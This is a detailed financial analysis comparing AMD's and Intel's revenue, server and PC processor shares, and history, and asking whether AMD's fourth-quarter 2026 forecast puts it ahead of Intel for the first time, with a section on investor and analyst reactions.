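Intel still sells more server CPUs than AMD, but the size of its lead depends on which chips are counted. By Mercury's usual measure, Intel shipped nearly twice as many as AMD in the third quarter. That measure follows the companies' own segments, so it includes Intel's networking and storage processors but not AMD's.

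Mercury's president, Dean McCarron, also calculated a narrower share for the second quarter, comparing only EPYC with Xeon SP, Intel's main line of data center processors. AMD's share was 46.4% on this measure and 34.5% on the usual one, according to Lilly (2026) in *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead*. This implies that nearly 40% of the Intel chips in the usual count weren't Xeon SPs. If that was also true in the third quarter, AMD's narrower share was about 47%, and the two companies sold similar numbers of the processors that run ordinary servers.

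Intel probably leads in server CPU revenue as well. AMD's server CPU revenue was at least about $4.3 billion in the third quarter. If Intel's entire $7.3 billion of data center revenue had come from server CPUs, AMD's share of the combined total would have been 37%. That share is too low because Intel's figure also includes custom chips. AMD had 35.5% of the units in Mercury's count, which would have brought it about 49% of the revenue if its average price were still 73% above Intel's. AMD would be ahead only if it had sold considerably more CPUs and fewer accelerators than its executives' statements suggest, or if a lot of Intel's data center revenue had come from other products.

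AMD is growing faster than Intel by both shipment estimates and reported revenue, but the two measures give different growth rates. Peddie estimates that the two companies shipped 8.13 million server CPUs in the third quarter, up 23% from 6.59 million a year earlier and close to Mercury's figure of 20%. Applying Mercury's market shares to Peddie's totals gives shipment growth of about 58% for AMD and 10% for Intel. But AMD's server CPU revenue more than doubled, and Intel's data center revenue rose by 78%.

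Higher prices and more expensive models could explain the difference. If AMD shipped 58% more chips and its revenue doubled, its average revenue per chip rose by at least 27%. Intel's rose by about 60%, although part of that came from custom chips. Peddie attributes a shift to higher-value products partly to AI agents, and customers who can't get enough server processors may also be willing to pay more for them. Intel's prices seem to have risen faster than AMD's, which would put AMD's share of server CPU revenue below the 49% estimate.

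AMD's gains in units don't show how many customers prefer its processors, because Xeons were in short supply.

### Desktops and laptops

Intel clearly leads AMD in PC processors, in both units and revenue. AMD's share of laptop processors has grown a lot over the past year, but its desktop share fell about five percentage points between the second and third quarters.

Mercury found it hard to say why. According to HardverFokusz.hu, Mercury's most likely explanation is that Intel sent more chips to the desktop market when demand for laptops weakened. Intel had previously supplied too few desktop processors, while AMD's desktop sales didn't show their usual seasonal growth. AMD also depends more than Intel on people who build gaming PCs, and a shortage of graphics cards had hurt that market.

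If AMD's desktop shipments were the same as in the second quarter, the change in share implies that Intel's rose by about 26%. But Intel's PC revenue fell by 9% from the second quarter. Laptops account for roughly three quarters of PC processors, and both companies' laptop shipments fell by more than 10%.

A year earlier, AMD's share rose although its own shipments barely grew, because Intel moved manufacturing capacity toward servers and shipped far fewer cheap laptop processors, according to Tom's Hardware. Quarterly changes in share can therefore reflect Intel's production decisions as much as customer demand.

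Unit counts match the companies' reported revenue less closely for PCs than for servers. In the second quarter, AMD had 30.3% of PC processor units but about 26% of the two companies' combined PC segment revenue. The simplest explanation is that Intel's PC segment includes edge chips and other products that aren't PC processors. If so, Intel's lead in PC processors is smaller than the segment revenues of $8.1 billion and $2.9 billion suggest. Alternatively, AMD's laptop processors may be cheaper than Intel's, although AMD's figures indicate that its desktop processors are more expensive.

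### The fall in PC shipments

Worldwide PC shipments fell by 21% to 22.4% in the third quarter, according to research firms cited by CNBC. Shipments of PC processors fell much less, down 6.5% from a year earlier to 60.8 million, according to Peddie. Desktop processors fell 13% and laptop processors fell 4%.

The two sets of figures measure different sales. AMD and Intel ship processors to PC makers, which ship finished computers weeks or months later. If computer shipments fall by a fifth while processor shipments fall by a fifteenth, PC makers are probably left with more processors than they need and will order fewer next time. Lilly quotes McCarron as saying that both companies expect PC processor sales to fall by more than 20% in the fourth quarter, which fits this explanation.

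Peddie instead says PC makers "kept inventories lean" during the third quarter after rebuilding them in the second. That is hard to reconcile with such a large gap between computers and processors. Some of the gap may come from processors people buy separately to build their own PCs, which don't count as PC shipments, but Peddie describes that market as weak too. Intel's statement that PC makers are using up stock supports the first explanation.

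A fall of more than 20% in PC sales would make AMD's forecast harder to meet, because it would reduce AMD's PC revenue by about $0.6 billion. If gaming and embedded revenue didn't change, Data Center revenue would have to rise 50% in one quarter, to about $12.8 billion, for AMD to report $17 billion. AMD's executives presumably allowed for weak PC sales when they made the forecast, but even more of the growth would then have to come from Helios and Venice.

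The research firm IDC expects PC shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026 and to fall again in 2027, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). AMD is planning for a fall of at least 10% in 2027, although Su told analysts she expected AMD to do better than the market, according to Kovar. The fourth quarter of 2026 may look especially bad compared with the same quarter of 2025, when many gamers bought early because they expected memory and storage prices to rise.

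### Why expensive memory hurts Intel more

AI data centers leave less memory for PCs partly because the same few manufacturers make both high-bandwidth memory for accelerators and ordinary memory for PCs. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes up more of a wafer than a gigabyte of PC memory, so when a manufacturer switches a production line to high-bandwidth memory, the PC market loses more gigabytes than the data centers gain. New factories take years to build. According to Android Authority, IDC estimates that supply agreements and committed AI orders already take about half of the available memory capacity.

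Suppose a $600 laptop contains $60 of memory, and the price of memory triples. If the manufacturer passes on the full increase, the laptop costs $720, or 20% more, even though its processor costs the same. Some buyers will keep their old laptops for another year, and AMD or Intel will lose those processor sales. Su said she would expect consumers to be more sensitive to such increases than businesses.

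Intel sells more PC chips than AMD, so a fall in PC sales would reduce its revenue more. If PC revenue fell 20% from the third quarter, Intel's total revenue would drop by about $1.6 billion, or 10%, and AMD's by $0.6 billion, or 4%. The $1.0 billion difference is two-thirds of AMD's expected $1.5 billion lead.

The memory shortage can also hurt AMD, because its graphics cards and Helios racks need memory. But it would mostly reduce AMD's profit margin or delay its sales, and AMD also sells the accelerators that help cause the shortage.

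The difference could last well beyond this quarter. If PC revenue in 2027 were 10% below its third-quarter pace, Intel would lose about $3.2 billion in revenue over the year and AMD about $1.2 billion. Cheaper memory would raise PC sales, and Intel would gain more than AMD.

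## How AMD's revenue caught up with Intel's

AMD has almost certainly not had higher quarterly revenue than Intel since the two companies were startups. It closed most of the gap after 2020, and Intel's falling sales contributed as much to that as AMD's growth did. If both companies' forecasts hold, AMD will lead in the fourth quarter, but Intel will still have about $9.5 billion more revenue for 2026 as a whole.

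### Whether AMD has ever outsold Intel

Intel was founded in July 1968 and AMD in May 1969, so the history in Tom's Hardware's phrase "for the first time in history" is 57 years long. The table gives annual revenue from the companies' accounts, in millions of dollars. AMD's fiscal year used to end in March, so its figures for 1980 and 1984 cover a period three months later than Intel's.

| | AMD | Intel | AMD's revenue as a share of Intel's |
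|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 4.6 | 9.4 | 49% |
| 1980 | 309 | 855 | 36% |
| 1984 | 931 | 1,629 | 57% |
| 1990 | 1,059 | 3,921 | 27% |
| 2000 | 4,644 | 33,726 | 14% |
| 2010 | 6,494 | 43,623 | 15% |
| 2015 | 3,991 | 55,355 | 7% |
| 2025 | 34,639 | 52,853 | 66% |

In every year from 1995 to 2021, AMD's revenue for the whole year was less than Intel's in its weakest quarter, so AMD didn't lead in any quarter of that period. The gap has been smaller since then, but Intel's quarterly revenue hasn't fallen below $11 billion, and AMD's first passed $10 billion at the end of 2025.

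An exception is more plausible in the mid-1980s. In 1984 AMD's revenue averaged about $233 million a quarter, and Intel's averaged $407 million. For AMD to pass Intel, Intel's revenue would have had to fall more than 40% below that average while AMD's held up. But in the 1985 slump, AMD's revenue fell by 38% in a year, while Intel's fell by 16%.

The earliest years are harder to check because neither company had publicly traded shares before October 1971, so they didn't have to publish quarterly accounts. Intel sold its first memory chips in 1969, and AMD began selling chips in 1970. AMD is very unlikely to have led in any quarter of that period, since Intel had revenue of about $4 million in 1970, when AMD was just starting. Any such quarter would also have come before either company sold a microprocessor.

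TechRadar rightly limits its claim about AMD's lead over Intel to "raw revenue", because AMD had already passed Intel in annual operating profit. In 2024 AMD had GAAP operating income of $1.9 billion, while Intel had an operating loss of $11.7 billion, which included $7.0 billion of restructuring and other charges. In 2025 AMD's operating income was $3.7 billion and Intel's operating loss was $2.2 billion.

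### Annual revenue since 2015

AMD's revenue grew almost ninefold between 2015 and 2025, but in the first half of that period Intel's lead in dollars widened. The table is in billions of dollars, and because of rounding, some gaps differ slightly from the difference between the revenue figures shown.

| | AMD | Intel | Intel's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.0 | 55.4 | 51.4 |
| 2016 | 4.3 | 59.4 | 55.1 |
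| 2017 | 5.3 | 62.8 | 57.5 |
| 2018 | 6.5 | 70.8 | 64.4 |
| 2019 | 6.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |
| 2020 | 9.8 | 77.9 | 68.1 |
| 2021 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 62.6 |
| 2022 | 23.6 | 63.1 | 39.5 |
| 2023 | 22.7 | 54.2 | 31.5 |
| 2024 | 25.8 | 53.1 | 27.3 |
| 2025 | 34.6 | 52.9 | 18.2 |

Intel's lead over AMD in annual revenue peaked at $68.1 billion in 2020 and had shrunk by $49.9 billion by 2025. AMD's revenue rose by $24.9 billion over those five years and Intel's fell by $25.0 billion, so AMD's growth and Intel's decline each account for about half of the change. AMD's forecast of $17 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026 is still below Intel's quarterly average in 2021, which was almost $20 billion.

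### Zen and the first EPYC servers

AMD's revenue fell by 28% in 2015, and the company lost $660 million. Its processors used a design called Bulldozer, introduced in 2011, in which pairs of cores (the units that carry out instructions) shared some of their circuits. This saved space on the chip, but each core was slow, and most PC programs of the time depended on the speed of one or two cores.

AMD replaced Bulldozer and its successors with a new design, Zen, in 2017. By AMD's measurements, a Zen core completed 52% more instructions than its predecessor at the same clock speed. AMD began selling Zen-based Ryzen processors for PCs in March 2017 and EPYC processors for servers in June.

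Zen saved AMD, but at first it didn't bring the company's revenue much closer to Intel's. AMD's revenue grew by about $2 billion, or half, between 2016 and 2018, while Intel's grew by more than $11 billion. AMD had almost no server customers left in 2017, and large companies test a new server processor for months before ordering it in large numbers. They also wanted to see whether AMD would deliver the next generation on time, since it had largely abandoned the server market a few years earlier.

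### Intel's manufacturing delays and AMD's move to TSMC

Intel had led the industry in manufacturing for decades. Each new process makes transistors smaller, so a company can fit more of them on a chip and run them on less power. Intel planned to sell chips from its 10-nanometer process around 2016, but it didn't ship them in large numbers until 2019, and its main Xeon line didn't use the process until April 2021. In July 2020 Intel announced that yields on the next process were a year behind its target.

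AMD spun off its factories in 2009 as a separate company, GlobalFoundries. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7-nanometer process, and AMD moved its most advanced chips to TSMC. Process names are partly marketing, and TSMC's 7-nanometer process was roughly comparable to Intel's 10-nanometer one. But TSMC could make these chips in volume while Intel was still struggling to do so.

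The second generation of EPYC, which AMD launched in August 2019, combined TSMC's process with a design that was easier to manufacture. AMD built each processor from several small chips, or chiplets, instead of one large one. If each defect ruins the chip it falls on, 20 defects ruin up to 20% of the chips on a wafer that holds 100 large ones, but at most 5% on a wafer that holds 400 small ones. AMD could therefore sell a server processor with 64 cores at a reasonable price, while Intel's standard Xeons had at most 28.

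AMD's revenue was nearly flat in 2019, then rose by 45% in 2020 and 68% in 2021. This timing is consistent with Intel's manufacturing delays causing the reversal, but the pandemic also raised demand for PCs, and Sony and Microsoft both launched game consoles with AMD chips in November 2020. Intel's delays gave customers a reason to try AMD, but they took years to reduce Intel's total revenue, which kept rising to a record in 2021.

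### Why Intel's revenue fell after 2021

Intel's revenue fell by $24.8 billion between 2021 and 2023, and most of that money didn't go to AMD. Part of the fall came from selling Intel's NAND flash memory business, which had brought in about $4.3 billion in 2021, to SK Hynix. Intel completed the first stage of the sale on December 29, 2021.

The largest part of Intel's revenue decline came from PCs, where its revenue fell from about $41 billion to $29 billion as people who had bought computers during the pandemic stopped buying. AMD's PC revenue fell by about a third in the same period, from $6.9 billion to $4.7 billion, so AMD can't have been the main cause.

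AMD hurt Intel more in data centers. Between 2021 and 2023, Intel's data center revenue fell from $22.7 billion to $15.5 billion, while AMD's rose from $3.7 billion to $6.5 billion. Even if all of AMD's growth came from Intel, it would explain only $2.8 billion of Intel's $7.2 billion decline. AMD's effect may have been larger, because competition can also force a company to cut prices for the customers it keeps. But cloud companies were also shifting spending from ordinary servers to Nvidia's accelerators, which would have hurt Intel even without competition from AMD.

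Intel's revenue then stopped falling, so AMD had to close the rest of the gap by growing. The gap shrank by $9.1 billion in 2025, with $8.9 billion of that coming from AMD's growth. More than half of AMD's growth came from Client and Gaming, where revenue rose by 51%, or about $4.9 billion, according to AMD. Data Center added $4.0 billion. AI chips, the common explanation for AMD overtaking Intel, explain its gains in 2026 much better than those in 2025, when its sales of chips for PCs and game consoles also grew strongly.

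### When AMD's data center revenue passed Intel's

AMD's data center revenue first passed Intel's in either 2024 or 2025, depending on how Intel defines its segment. For the third quarter of 2024, AMD reported about $3.5 billion and Intel about $3.3 billion, and journalists noted at the time that AMD had taken the lead. In early 2025, Intel added networking and edge products to the segment and recalculated its earlier results to match. This raised its revenue for the third quarter of 2024 to more than $4.1 billion, above AMD's.

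The next table shows figures in billions of dollars, using Intel's current definition. Some of the earlier figures are calculated from growth rates that the companies gave a year later.

| | AMD | Intel | AMD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 3.9 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Q1 2025 | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.2 | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| Q3 2025 | 4.3 | 4.1 | +0.2 |
| Q4 2025 | 5.4 | 4.7 | +0.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 5.1 | +0.7 |
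| Q2 2026 | 6.7 | 6.3 | +0.5 |
| Q3 2026 | 8.5 | 7.3 | +1.2 |

By this measure AMD took the lead in the third quarter of 2025 and has kept it for five quarters. But Intel had slightly more data center revenue for 2025 as a whole, $16.9 billion against $16.6 billion, because it led in the first half of the year.

AMD caught up with Intel by selling accelerators. It launched the Instinct MI300 series in December 2023 and had more than $5 billion of accelerator revenue in 2024. Its data center revenue nearly doubled that year, from $6.5 billion to $12.6 billion, and accelerators accounted for most of the increase. Without them, AMD's data center revenue would have been less than half of Intel's. Intel's earlier accelerator line, Gaudi, sold poorly, and the company gave up its target of $500 million in Gaudi revenue for 2024.

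### The gap from quarter to quarter

AMD has gained on Intel unevenly. The figures below are in billions of dollars. They come from the companies' releases, except those for the latest quarter, which come from Blackwood for AMD and Xinhua for Intel. The last row uses the midpoints of the two forecasts.

| | AMD | Intel | Intel's lead | AMD's revenue as a share of Intel's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 7.44 | 12.67 | 5.23 | 59% |
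| Q2 2025 | 7.69 | 12.86 | 5.17 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 9.25 | 13.65 | 4.41 | 68% |
| Q4 2025 | 10.27 | 13.67 | 3.40 | 75% |
| Q1 2026 | 10.25 | 13.58 | 3.32 | 76% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.54 | 16.13 | 4.59 | 72% |
| Q3 2026 | 13.38 | 16.51 | 3.13 | 81% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 17.00 | 15.50 | −1.50 | 110% |

Intel's lead shrank through 2025 because its revenue barely moved while AMD's grew. The lead widened again in the second quarter of 2026, even though AMD had its best quarter up to that point. AMD's revenue rose $1.3 billion from the first quarter, but Intel's rose $2.6 billion, about half of it from PCs and half from data centers. Tan called this Intel's "strongest revenue growth in more than fifteen years" when the company published the results (Intel, 2026). Three months earlier, Intel (2026) had reported that its PC revenue grew just 1% from the year before.

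A straight-line projection from the 2025 revenue figures would have put AMD ahead of Intel around the second quarter of 2027, about two quarters later than the forecasts now suggest. The projection would have been far off for the second quarter of 2026, and it could not have accounted for the Helios racks or the fall in PC orders.

The companies' forecasts for the fourth quarter also imply a much larger change than any in the table. AMD reduced Intel's lead by $2.1 billion over the six quarters from early 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, and the forecast change is a further $4.6 billion in three months. The trend therefore makes it plausible that AMD would pass Intel at some point, but it is weak evidence that this will happen in the fourth quarter.

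### Xilinx, Altera and other deals

The revenue gap narrowed partly because the two companies bought and sold businesses. In February 2022, AMD completed its purchase of Xilinx, the largest maker of FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits a customer can rearrange after buying them. Intel had owned Altera, the second-largest maker, since 2015, and later sold most of it.

Much of AMD's growth in 2022 came from acquiring Xilinx. AMD's revenue rose by $7.2 billion that year, and about $4.3 billion of that came from the Embedded segment, which included most of Xilinx. Without the increase in Embedded, AMD's revenue would have grown by about 17% instead of 44%.

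Intel sold 51% of Altera on September 12, 2025. A company normally counts all the revenue of a business it controls, even if it owns only part of the shares, and none once it gives up control. Intel therefore stopped counting Altera's revenue that day, though it still owns 49% of the company. Intel's revenue for the third quarter of 2025 included Altera's sales for nearly 11 of the 13 weeks, so growth in the rest of its business since then has been slightly higher than the reported rates.

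Intel's revenue no longer includes Altera's, which is probably between $0.4 billion and $0.5 billion a quarter. Intel put Altera's revenue at $1.54 billion for 2024, or nearly $0.4 billion a quarter. Intel's "all other" category, which included Altera, fell from $1.11 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 to $0.57 billion a year later. That $0.54 billion fall is only a rough guide to Altera's revenue, because the category also includes Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and several smaller businesses.

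The table shows the fourth-quarter forecasts after these changes, in billions of dollars. The figure used for Altera is $0.5 billion, and AMD's Embedded revenue is assumed to stay at $1.1 billion.

| | AMD | Intel | AMD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts as published | 17.0 | 15.5 | +1.5 |
| Altera added back to Intel | 17.0 | 16.0 | +1.0 |
| Embedded removed from AMD | 15.9 | 15.5 | +0.4 |
| Both changes | 15.9 | 16.0 | −0.1 |

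AMD would still lead if Intel's programmable chip business were added back or if AMD's Embedded segment were removed. Intel would come out barely ahead only if both changes were made. Removing Embedded takes out processors that AMD designed itself as well as former Xilinx products. A fairer comparison would count programmable chips for both companies, which would put AMD ahead by $1.0 billion, or for neither, which would put it ahead by roughly $0.4 billion. The smaller lead is within the error of either forecast, so without Xilinx it would be close to a toss-up which company led.

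AMD's revenue also excludes sales from a server manufacturing business that it could have kept. In March 2025, AMD bought ZT Systems, which designs and builds servers for cloud companies. It wanted ZT's engineers, who later helped it develop racks, and it sold the manufacturing business in the fourth quarter of 2025. Because AMD planned that sale from the start, it reported the business as a "discontinued operation", which means that the business's profit or loss appears on a single line and its sales don't count as AMD's revenue.

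ZT had revenue of roughly $10 billion a year when AMD agreed to buy it in 2024, nearly all of it from manufacturing. If AMD had kept ZT's factories and their sales had stayed at that level, the factories would have added about $2.5 billion a quarter to AMD's revenue. Intel's lead would then have been about $1.9 billion instead of $4.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and about $0.6 billion by the third quarter of 2026. AMD's profit margin would have been lower, however, because building servers for other companies earns little profit on each dollar of sales.

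### AMD's 2026 revenue compared with Intel's

Even if AMD leads in the fourth quarter, Intel would still have more revenue for the full year. The following totals, in billions of dollars, combine each company's results for the first three quarters with its forecast for the fourth.

| | AMD | Intel | Intel's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three quarters of 2026 | 35.2 | 46.2 | 11.0 |
| Fourth quarter (forecast) | 17.0 | 15.5 | −1.5 |
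| Full year 2026 (implied) | 52.2 | 61.7 | 9.5 |
| Full year 2025 | 34.6 | 52.9 | 18.2 |

AMD's revenue would grow by 51% in 2026 and Intel's by 17%, making Intel's lead for the year about half as large as in 2025. Even if AMD finished at the top of its forecast range and Intel at the bottom, Intel's revenue for the year would be $8.5 billion higher. AMD would need about $26.5 billion in the fourth quarter to match Intel's total for the year.

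Intel would also have its best year since 2022. AMD is catching up even though Intel is growing again, which it was not in 2022 and 2023. However, Intel expects its revenue to fall this quarter.

The first full year in which AMD could lead is 2027. If both companies repeated their fourth-quarter forecasts in every quarter of that year, AMD's revenue would be $68 billion and Intel's $62 billion. In that case, AMD's revenue over the latest four quarters would pass Intel's in the second quarter of 2027, once Intel's strong second quarter of 2026 dropped out of the four-quarter total. If AMD instead reaches the $94 billion implied by its own forecast for 2027, Intel would need to increase its revenue by more than 50% to stay ahead.

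## How investors and analysts reacted

Analysts hadn't expected AMD to overtake Intel this quarter. AMD's forecast was 5% above their average estimate, and Intel's seems to have been about 9% below it. AMD's shares rose by about 7% on the evening of November 3 but lost most or all of that gain the next day. They have since moved by much more, mostly because of news about the wider AI industry.

### How far AMD beat expectations

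The table compares AMD's results with consensus, in billions of dollars except for margin and earnings per share. LSEG compiled the revenue and fourth-quarter estimates, which Dina took from CNBC. The earnings estimate is from FactSet, as cited in MarketWatch's *Here's why AMD's stock is rising* (2026). The other estimates are from *AMD强势安抚华尔街AI焦虑* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 智通财经.

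| | AMD | Consensus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Q3 | 13.38 | 13.09 | +2% |
| Data Center revenue | 8.55 | 8.2 | +4% |
| Client and Gaming revenue | 3.72 | 3.79 | −2% |
| Non-GAAP gross margin | 56% | 56.1% | about level |
| Non-GAAP operating income | 3.92 | 3.68 | +7% |
| Non-GAAP earnings per share | $2.09 | $1.95 | +7% |
| Free cash flow | 0.55 | 1.97 | −72% |
| Revenue forecast, Q4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | +5% |

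AMD's revenue beat expectations by 2%, too small a difference to be called "crushing" them, as some of the press did. Analysts' average estimate was barely above AMD's own forecast of $13.0 billion, although AMD had beaten its forecasts by at least 3% in each of the previous five quarters. Adding 3% to AMD's forecast would have given $13.4 billion, almost exactly the actual result.

The fourth-quarter forecast was more surprising, though the size of the surprise depends on which estimate it is compared with. It was 4.4% above an S&P consensus of $16.29 billion used in StockStory's *AMD (NASDAQ:AMD) surprises with Q3 sales, stock soars* (2026). Analysts may have been more optimistic earlier. Sharma's *AMD postQ* (2026) reports that in August they expected revenue of $51.5 billion for 2026. Subtracting AMD's first-half revenue and the analysts' third-quarter estimate leaves about $16.6 billion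 for the fourth quarter, only 2% less than AMD's forecast.

The outlook for 2027 was also close to what analysts expected. AMD predicted revenue growth of more than 80%, and MarketWatch reports that analysts had been assuming about 77%.

### What analysts had expected from Intel

Sources give different figures for analysts' consensus estimate of Intel's fourth-quarter revenue. Martin (2026), in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*, gives $15.61 billion, which would put the midpoint of Intel's forecast less than 1% below expectations. EconoTimes' *Intel Forecasts Fourth-Quarter EPS Below Consensus After Q3 Beat* (2026) gives $17.018 billion, which would put the midpoint 9% below.

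The higher revenue estimate is much more plausible. The two sources nearly agree on expected earnings per share, at 44 and 43 cents, so it would be odd for their revenue estimates to differ by $1.4 billion. The analyst who questioned Intel's managers on the call put the shortfall at about $1.8 billion, which also fits the higher estimate better. The lower one may include estimates that analysts hadn't updated for months, or be a mistake.

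The comparison with AMD depends on which estimate for Intel is used. If analysts had expected $15.6 billion from Intel and $16.2 billion from AMD, they would already have been predicting that AMD would lead. With the higher Intel estimate of about $17 billion, they expected Intel to lead by about $0.8 billion, whereas the companies' forecasts put AMD ahead by $1.5 billion. Intel's low forecast accounts for about $1.5 billion of that $2.3 billion change, or roughly two-thirds, and AMD's high forecast accounts for the other $0.8 billion.

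Intel's shares fell by around 16% in after-hours trading on October 29, according to Martin, and by 20% or more according to later reports that evening. On October 30 they fell by 29%, which MarketWatch says wiped out $140 billion of market value. Wheatley says "more than 30%", perhaps because the shares were lower at some point that day. Dina calls it Intel's steepest fall in decades.

Investors sold Intel's shares even though its data center revenue beat consensus by 11.1%, a wider margin than AMD's. Its PC revenue was 8.9% below consensus, and the forecast suggested the PC business would weaken further. Goldman Sachs also saw a risk that Intel would keep losing market share in server processors, according to EconoTimes.

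AMD's market value had passed Intel's long before either company gave its fourth-quarter forecast. At the November 3 closing price, AMD was worth about $790 billion. Intel was worth roughly $340 billion after its shares fell, based on MarketWatch's figures, although it still had more revenue than AMD. Investors pay for expected profit and growth, so a first quarterly lead in revenue matters less to them than to the press.

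### AMD's share price before and after the report

Investors had been selling AI chip stocks before AMD reported. AMD's shares fell by about 8% in a week, according to *AMD's Data Center Sales Nearly Doubled and the Stock Is Jumping* (Jadeja, 2026). On November 3, they rose 3.65% to close at $483.90, still 27% below their October 6 record of about $658.52. *U.S. stocks trade mixed as chips rebound* (Xinhua, 2026) described gains across the chip industry that day.

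Reports of the after-hours rise in AMD's share price range from 5% to 14%, partly because reporters checked the price at different times. StockStory gives 6.7% immediately after AMD's report. 智通财经 says the rise peaked at over 9% and then eased to about 7%, and Wheatley later reported more than 5%. The highest figure, 14%, is from 每日经济新闻's *AMD美股盘后一度涨超14%* (2026). That figure may reflect a single unusual trade, because few people trade after the market closes.

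The rise barely lasted into the next day. AMD's shares must have closed at roughly $490 on November 4, only about 1% above their price before the report. This estimate is worked back from later prices. *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound* (Moadel, 2026) reports that AMD traded at $437.11 on the morning of November 6, up 8% from the previous close. The November 5 close was therefore about $405, after a 17% fall that day.

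EconoTimes' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (2026) gives a smaller fall of 13.53% for November 5, which would put the November 4 close nearer $470. But 每日经济新闻's *AMD连续两个交易日大幅反弹，当日上涨8.8%* (2026) also gives 17%. AMD still did better than its industry on November 4, when an index of chip stocks fell 3.1%.

The table shows how the price moved over the following month. "About" marks prices calculated from later prices and percentage changes.

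| | Closing price | Change on the day | News that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 3 | $483.90 | +3.7% | AMD reports after the close |
| November 4 | about $490 | about +1% | Democrats have won both houses of Congress |
| November 5 | about $405 | −17% | Fears of limits on data centers |
| November 12 | about $585 | +6% | Nvidia's chief executive has resigned |
| November 13 | $535.83 | −8.4% | AI hardware shares fall |
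| November 27 | $418.68 | +3.1% | Technology shares rise |
| December 3 | about $490 | – | – |

The fall on November 5 had little to do with AMD's results. *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that investors worried Democrats would block data center projects, and that voters had passed most of 41 ballot measures on slowing data center construction. Concern about the high prices of AI shares may also have contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that coverage of the sell-off didn't establish the election as its only cause.

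New limits on construction could reduce AMD's sales in later years but would probably have little effect this quarter, because most of the racks AMD delivers by December 26 should go into buildings that are finished or nearly finished.

AMD then gained 44% in five trading days. Part of this was a recovery from the sell-off, but investors also bought shares in Nvidia's competitors after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, according to 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026). The gains soon disappeared. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Hardware Stocks Sold Off Hard on November 13, 2026* (2026) attributes the next day's fall to changing views of AI spending rather than company news. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) reports that by November 19, investors were worried that the AI boom might be over.

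AMD's shares traded between $370.40 and $594 in November (EconoTimes, *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High*, 2026). By December 3 they were back at about $490, close to their price before the report. The next morning they fell nearly 9%, to $448.31, in another broad sell-off of chip stocks (EconoTimes, *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4*, 2026). AMD doesn't seem to have changed its $17 billion forecast during this period.

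### Analysts who expect the shares to rise

Most analysts who cover AMD recommend its shares. Jadeja counts 44 who rate them Buy or better and none who rate them Sell. Analysts at banks and brokers rarely tell clients to sell, so the count is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it may seem. The analysts' price targets, which usually give the price they expect in a year, vary more than their ratings.

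| | Rating | Price target | Compared with the November 3 close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies | Buy | $650, unchanged | +34% |
| Oppenheimer | – | $600, raised | +24% |
| HSBC | Cautious | $540, raised | +12% |
| Morgan Stanley | Equal weight | $510, raised from $465 | +5% |

Jefferies kept its price target after the results, according to dpa-AFX's *JEFFERIES stuft AMD auf 'Buy'* (2026). Oppenheimer raised its target, which *Kursziel 600 Dollar* (2026) links to AMD's data center growth. HSBC also raised its target but kept a cautious rating, and *AMD trotzt der PC-Flaute* (2026) credits server CPUs with making up for the weak PC market. Morgan Stanley rates AMD "equal weight", which means roughly that it expects the stock to do about as well as the others it covers. It raised its target the day before AMD reported, according to Lincoln (2026), in *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock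 Price Expected to Rise*, so the new target doesn't reflect the $17 billion forecast.

Rhodes (2026) reported in *Amd Share Price Faces $650 Target From 56 Analysts* on November 12 that analysts' median target of $650 implied a 28% rise in AMD's share price. But the target was only 18% above the previous day's close, which Garza (2026) gave as $552.90 in *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Jumps 7.3%*.

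The main argument for AMD is that customers are still spending heavily on AI. Jake Behan of Direxion, which runs exchange-traded funds, told MarketWatch that there had been "plenty of skepticism around AI spending" before the report and that AMD gave investors a reason to keep their AI shares. After Huang resigned, Jed Ellerbroek, a fund manager at Argent, argued that if Nvidia's chips stopped being the best, customers would buy AMD's or Google's instead, and demand for such chips would not fall.

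Behan's argument is better supported for the fourth quarter, because AMD had already billed data center customers $8.5 billion in the third quarter. Ellerbroek's argument is about what might happen if Nvidia lost its lead. Even if that happened soon, AMD could gain little from it before December 26 because it is already short of supply.

### Worries about cash, margins and valuation

Free cash flow was the clearest disappointment, at little more than a quarter of what analysts expected. Jadeja contrasts AMD's $554 million with the $13.7 billion that Broadcom, another maker of AI chips, generated in a quarter, but accepts that AMD was building inventory for 2027. StockStory calls inventory the only concern in a good quarter. By its measure, AMD held enough inventory for 24 more days of sales than its five-year average. Su said AMD knows where its accelerators are going, but that doesn't show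 when AMD will receive the cash.

智通财经 also questions whether AMD can maintain its gross margin as it sells more racks. Su said in the results statement that she was confident of "expanding profitability" over the coming years. AMD could achieve this even with a lower gross margin if its running costs keep growing more slowly than revenue. Its non-GAAP operating margin in the third quarter was 29%, compared with the 28% analysts expected.

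Valuation is a bigger concern for anyone buying the shares. Jadeja puts AMD's price at 182 times its earnings per share over the past year, compared with 42 times for Nvidia. AMD's figure looks too high, probably because it is based on old earnings. AMD earned about $3.67 a share under GAAP in the first nine months of 2026, and the November 3 price was about 132 times that. Adding another quarter's profit would lower the ratio further.

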